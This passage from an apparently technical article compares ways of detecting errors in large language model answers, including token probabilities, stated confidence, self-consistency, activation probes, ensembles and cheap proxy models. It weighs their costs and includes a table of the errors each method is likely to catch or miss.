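Gabriel and Wang's comparison is more convincing because both methods score the same answers, and the one that needs less computation does at least as well. Hamidieh and colleagues also match the number of samples, but their method requires access to five models. Shrivastava and colleagues found that adding the proxy's probability still helped after repeated sampling from GPT-4 and took little extra computation.

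A proxy that costs 0.1 units does not need to outperform a method that uses ten samples. It is more useful to compare the proxy with what the same money would otherwise buy, such as part of one extra answer from the larger model. The developer should also combine the proxy's score with any free signal, such as stated confidence, and measure the improvement. A proxy with a modest AUROC on its own can be worth using if it finds errors that the free signal misses.

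### Matching the method to the error

The best choice depends on what the interface allows and which errors matter most. Costs are in the same units as before.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Errors it is likely to find | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the larger model | Almost 0 | Hesitant guesses in short answers | Confident errors |
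| Stated confidence | Text | Almost 0 | Questions the model recognizes as beyond its knowledge | Misconceptions, and most errors of poorly calibrated models |
| Self-consistency or semantic entropy | Text from repeated calls | 5 to 10 | Invented details that change between attempts | Errors the model repeats |
| Probe on the larger model | Activations and graded answers | Almost 0 | Errors like those in its training data, including some confident ones | Unfamiliar kinds of error |
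| Similar-sized ensemble | Text from several comparable models | About 10 | Confident errors that the other models do not share | Shared misconceptions |
| Proxy answers the question | Question and a proxy | 0.1 | Errors on questions that are hard for both models | Errors on questions that look easy |
| Proxy reads the answer | Question, answer and the proxy's probabilities | 0.1 or less | Improbable details, and actions that conflict with the request | Plausible errors outside the proxy's knowledge |
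| Sampling plus a proxy | Text from both models | 10 to 11 | Changing answers, and repeated errors if the proxy checks those too | Errors that both models repeat |
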